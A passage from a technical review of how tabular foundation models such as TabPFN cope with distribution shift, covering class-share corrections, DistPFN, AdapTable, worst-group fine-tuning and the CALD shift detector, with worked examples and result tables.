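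Nguyen and colleagues later got less encouraging results when they tried the drift model on the 14 shifts they had measured with other models. Accuracy on the shifted rows fell by 1.4 percentage points on average, and by 2.2 points on the shifts that did serious harm. But many of those shifts are between hospitals or styles of picture, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained to extrapolate over time to handle them. The drift model also has the same small size limit as the first TabPFN. Prior Labs has since added time-ordered tables to the pretraining of TabPFN-3, but its successor still got worse on later periods when the context filled up with old rows.

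### Correcting for new class shares

A pure label shift needs no new model. The bank could correct its predictions by dividing the odds of repayment by three, and the general form of that correction, for any number of classes, is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

*TAFFY* uses the same relation to create artificial label shifts. Suppose the context has equal numbers of classes A and B, and the model gives a row a 0.6 probability of being B. If only 10% of the new rows are B, the two terms are

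$$\text{B: } 0.6 \cdot \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.12, \qquad \text{A: } 0.4 \cdot \frac{0.9}{0.5} = 0.72.$$

Dividing by their sum gives B a probability of $0.12/0.84 \approx 0.14$, so the predicted class changes from B to A.

The correction depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. According to *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026), TabPFN is well calibrated when the classes in its context are balanced, but gives too much probability to the larger class when they are not. One option is therefore to balance the context and then apply the correction, although balancing usually means leaving out rows.

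The harder problem is that the user rarely knows the new class shares. Averaging the model's predictions over the new rows does not give them. Suppose some feature value occurs in 80% of B rows and 20% of A rows, so that with a balanced context the model gives B a probability of 0.8 where the value is present and 0.2 elsewhere. If 10 of 100 new rows are B, about 26 rows have the value. The average prediction is then

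$$0.26 \cdot 0.8 + 0.74 \cdot 0.2 \approx 0.36,$$

far above the true share of 0.10, because every prediction still assumes equal classes. Correcting the predictions with 0.36 as the new share and averaging again gives 0.27, and further rounds converge on 0.10. This is the EM algorithm again, here applied to class shares. It needs a batch of unlabelled rows, and with a small batch or poorly calibrated predictions it can settle on the wrong shares.

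### A correction from a single row

DistPFN avoids estimating the new shares. In *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment* (2026), Lee puts the model's own prediction for a row in the place of $p_{\text{new}}(y)$. With $\hat p(y)$ for that prediction and $p_{\text{context}}(y)$ for the class shares in the context, the rule is

$$\tilde p(y) \propto \hat p(y)\,\frac{\hat p(y)}{p_{\text{context}}(y)} = \frac{\hat p(y)^2}{p_{\text{context}}(y)}.$$

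For example, if 10% of the context rows are B and the model gives B a probability of 0.3 for a query row, the terms are $0.3^2/0.1 = 0.90$ for B and $0.7^2/0.9 = 0.54$ for A, so B rises to 0.62. With this context, the rule predicts B for any query row where the model gives it more than 0.25, instead of more than 0.5. If the two classes were equally common in the new data, the exact formula would give B 0.79, so DistPFN makes part of that correction.

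The rule does not use the new class shares. In the example with a balanced context, it would change B's probability from 0.6 to 0.69, but the correct probability is 0.14. When the classes are equally common in the context, the rule can never change the predicted class. It works when the context is unbalanced and the new data are either less unbalanced or unbalanced in the opposite direction.

Lee tested the rule on 253 tables, creating the shift by resampling the context rows so that classes that are rare in the test rows became common in the context. At the strongest setting, DistPFN raised TabPFN v2's accuracy from 72.7% to 76.9%. These are the results without a shift and averaged over all the shifted settings:

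| Correction applied to TabPFN v2 | Accuracy without shift | Average accuracy with shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| New shares estimated by EM | 80.1% | 78.6% |
| New shares estimated by another standard method | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| DistPFN | 81.8% | 78.9% |
| DistPFN-T | 81.8% | 79.2% |
| True new shares | 81.8% | 79.6% |

DistPFN-T softens the prediction before using it as the correction factor. The amount of softening depends on how far the prediction is from the class shares in the context. This helped TabICL more than TabPFN, raising TabICL's average accuracy under shift from 74.2% to 77.7%.

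DistPFN's main advantage over EM is that it doesn't reduce accuracy when there is no shift. This is a little surprising, since lowering the threshold for rare classes should make a perfectly calibrated model less accurate. Possibly few rows have predicted probabilities between the old and new thresholds, or the rule offsets TabPFN's bias towards the larger class.

The shift in the resampled tables is close to a pure label shift. On two real shifts from TableShift, the gains were smaller, from 58.9% to 60.0% on a diabetes table and from 79.5% to 79.9% on an income table.

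### Using a batch of unlabelled rows

*AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does estimate the new class shares, and it works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. For each batch of new rows, it divides the predictions by the old class shares, averages them, and mixes the result with a running estimate from earlier batches. If the old classes were equally common, the division changes nothing, so the average in the example above would still be 0.36.

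AdapTable also calibrates each prediction, making it more or less confident, before correcting it. A small separate network sets the size of this adjustment for each row, using the model's prediction and how far the batch's columns have moved from their training averages. The final output is the mean of the calibrated prediction and the corrected one.

Kim and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the individual classes, on six TableShift tasks. The method raised a plain neural network's score on HELOC, the home-equity loan task, from 53.2% to 65.8%. It raised CatBoost's score on five tasks and lowered it on Voting, from 80.4% to 79.6%. CatBoost gained most on Childhood Lead, from 50.0% to 62.8%, where the uncorrected model behaved like one that always predicts the most common class. Part of that gain probably comes from a better decision threshold, which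 would have helped even without a shift.

The study also tried five methods that update a neural network's weights by gradient descent on unlabelled rows. None of them raised balanced accuracy by more than 0.3 points on any task, and some lowered it. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that rows of one class form a separate cluster inside the network, which held for the images they examined but not for HELOC. On HELOC, correcting the predictor's outputs without changing its weights did help.

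*Prior-Free Tabular Test-Time Adaptation* (He and Shi, 2026) extends this approach to cases where the old class shares are also unknown, and it aligns the features of old and new rows. With a model that learns from context, the user can always find the old shares by counting the labels in the context.

### A few labelled rows from the new data

None of these corrections can repair a concept shift, because that takes labels from the new data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests how much 32 such labels help.

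Zeng and colleagues used three tables of US census data and trained on one state to predict in another, which gave 7,650 combinations of states and task. The same person can have different prospects in two states for reasons the table does not record, such as the local economy. To bring in outside knowledge, they wrote each row as text ("The [feature name] is [value]") and had a language model turn it into 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. They trained a small neural network on the embeddings from the first state and then fine-tuned it on 32 labelled rows from the second, without changing the language model's weights.

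The table shows how often this approach beat every method that used the ordinary columns, among the pairs where the best method led by more than one percentage point.

| Task | Embeddings, no fine-tuning on the new state | Embeddings, fine-tuned on 32 rows |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving house | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

On the insurance task, fine-tuning added 1.2 percentage points on average, but 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the worst shifts. Tuning all the small network's weights and using LoRA gave similar results. Even the version without fine-tuning used 32 labelled rows from the new state to choose its settings. On two of the three tasks, splitting 64 labelled rows evenly between choosing settings and fine-tuning worked better than using all 64 to choose settings.

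Zeng and colleagues also report that their approach did much better than in-context learning, but neither in-context model had the same data as their fine-tuned network. TabPFN got 1,024 rows, all from the old state, and GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, got 32 rows, all from the new one. The fine-tuned network learned from both states, with up to 20,000 old rows available. A current tabular model could take all of these rows as context, with a column for the state, which would make the comparison fair. The outcome isn't obvious, because 32 new rows among 20,000 old ones could easily have little effect on its predictions.

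### Tuning for the worst-off group

A model can also fail because some kinds of row were rare in its context. In a subpopulation shift, the groups stay the same and only their shares change. If a share $\Delta$ of the rows moves from a group with error rate $R_1$ to one with error rate $R_2$, the overall error changes by

$$\Delta\,(R_2 - R_1).$$

In the bank's covariate shift, a tenth of the applicants moved from a group with a 10% error rate to one with a 40% error rate, so accuracy fell from 75% to 72%. If all groups had the same error rate, changing their shares of the applicants would not affect accuracy.

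In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulate a context in which two groups make up 45% of the rows each and two others make up 5% each. For a typical query row from a large group, TabPFN-3 puts 97% of its last-step attention on context rows from the same group. For a typical row from a small group, it puts only 23% there, so the labels of other groups dominate the prediction. They therefore fine-tune the model for the group with the highest loss.

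The method clusters the frozen model's row vectors within each class and treats every cluster as a group, so it does not need the real groups. It keeps 70% of the rows as context and measures each group's loss on the rest. Each training step raises the weights of the groups with high losses, then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. For example, with a step size of 1, two equally weighted groups with losses of 0.2 and 0.8 get new weights of 0.35 and 0.65.

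The gradient steps change only 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of TabPFN-3. These form a small network that rescales the query vector in the last attention step, so the method resembles DiagScale. In the simulation, the method raised the share of small-group rows' attention that went to their own group from 23% to 56%.

Kim, Jo and Chae then tested the method on five common tabular datasets and on the income task in three states. The table shows the mean accuracy over groups, then the accuracy of the worst group.

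| Test | Frozen TabPFN-3 | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tuned for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five tables | 73.8% / 47.9% | 73.9% / 48.0% | 79.3% / 72.6% |
| Within Arizona | 78.2% / 59.9% | 78.2% / 60.4% | 78.8% / 70.4% |
| Within Michigan | 77.7% / 63.5% | 78.2% / 65.0% | 78.9% / 71.9% |
| Within Massachusetts | 83.0% / 77.0% | 83.0% / 77.0% | 80.0% / 70.9% |
| Arizona to Massachusetts | 78.0% / 61.6% | 78.0% / 62.1% | 78.4% / 69.7% |
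| Michigan to Arizona | 76.8% / 59.1% | 76.8% / 58.8% | 78.5% / 68.8% |
| Massachusetts to Michigan | 79.7% / 71.9% | 79.6% / 72.2% | 78.7% / 66.4% |

The worst group gained almost 25 points on the five tables. But both measures fell in the two tests that used training data from Massachusetts, where the frozen model's worst group already did fairly well. A second version of the method, which builds its groups differently, also lowered both measures there, but by less.

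The gain comes from the change of objective, since training the same 8,320 numbers with the ordinary loss left worst-group accuracy at 47.3%. The method takes 24 seconds per result, compared with 214 for ordinary fine-tuning and 5 for the frozen model.

The study's definition of groups makes the gains look larger than many users would find them. Each group combines an attribute with a label, so pairing sex with income would give four groups, one of them women with high incomes. A model that simply predicts the rarer label more often will do better on the groups with that label. The mean also counts every group equally, however few rows it has, so it could rise while ordinary accuracy on unshifted data falls.

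DistPFN, one of the rival methods in this test, had a worst-group accuracy of 46.6% on the five tables, slightly below frozen TabPFN-3. On the transfers between states, it reached 65.1%, slightly above TabPFN-3's 64.2%. Correcting for class shares evidently does little for a group that is rare within its class.

### Detecting a harmful shift

A user who cannot repair a shift may still want a warning. Comparing the features of old and new rows is not enough, since a large change in the features can leave accuracy intact. Nguyen and colleagues designed a test called CALD that looks for shifts that hurt the model. It needs a batch of new rows without labels and some held-out labelled rows from the old data, the anchor rows:

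1. Record the model's predictions for the new batch.
2. Fine-tune the last part of the model for 50 steps with two aims. It should stay correct on the anchor rows and contradict its recorded predictions on the new batch.
3. Measure the loss on the anchor rows, then restore the original weights.
4. Do the same beforehand with 50 batches of old data. Raise an alarm if the new batch gives a lower anchor loss than 95% of those.

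A low loss is the warning sign because it means the tuning could spoil the model's predictions on the batch without spoiling them on the anchor rows. This can happen when the new rows are unlike the anchor rows and the model is unsure about them. The two aims conflict when the new rows resemble the anchor rows, because any change that spoils the predictions on the batch also spoils them on the anchor rows.

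Nguyen and colleagues prove that the rate of false alarms on unshifted data is at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen level and $K$ is the number of old batches. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $K = 50$, the bound is 7%. The guarantee requires a learning rate fixed in advance, but for the main experiments they chose it using data known to have shifted. When they fixed the rate in advance, average detection was similar and the rate of false alarms stayed close to the bound.

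The main experiments count a shift as harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 percentage points, which was true of seven of the 14 shifts. Averaging the published rates over each half gives the following errors for batches of 128 rows:

| Monitor | Harmful shifts missed | False alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabPFN-2.5 | 23% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICLv2 | 5% | 43% |
| The model's highest class probability | 5% | 55% |
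| GradOrth, a score based on gradients | 24% | 36% |

With TabPFN-2.5, CALD missed 81% of the batches in a shift between hospitals and 54% in a shift between backgrounds in bird photographs. With TabICLv2, it detected nearly all the batches in both shifts. On harmless shifts, CALD's alarms ranged from none on a table of adult incomes to almost constant on tables of bank customers and hospital readmissions. The bank table is a borderline case because accuracy fell by 4.4 points there, whereas accuracy rose on the readmissions table.

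Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD has the best balance of the 16 monitors they compared. The averages support this only weakly. Tracking the model's confidence, with no fine-tuning, missed as few harmful shifts as the better version of CALD and gave somewhat more false alarms. Their theorem on why CALD detects shifts applies only to very severe ones, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it.

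Another study of the same problem reached a similar conclusion. According to a review printed in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the study found that tests based on a PFN's internal workings were no better at detecting covariate shift than tests that work for any model. A test that used only the PFN's predictions did better than two established detectors. The study also found that no method could detect a pure concept shift, which leaves the unlabelled rows unchanged. CALD does not cover pure label shift or concept shift, so the bank could not rely on it to warn of a recession or a change in who repays.

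### What each method needs

The methods differ in what they require from the user. "New" below refers to the shifted data.

| Method | New labels | Batch of new unlabelled rows | Gradient steps by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | No | No, but rows need a time stamp | No |
| Correction with known class shares | No, but the new shares | No | No |
| Correction with shares from EM | No | Yes | No |
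| DistPFN | No | No, one row is enough | No |
| AdapTable | No | Yes | Only for the separate calibration network |
| Embeddings with fine-tuning | 32 for tuning, 32 for choosing settings | No | Yes, on a small network |
| Tuning for the worst group | No | No | Yes, on 8,320 numbers |
| CALD (detection only) | No, but held-out old labels | Yes | Yes, undone after each check |
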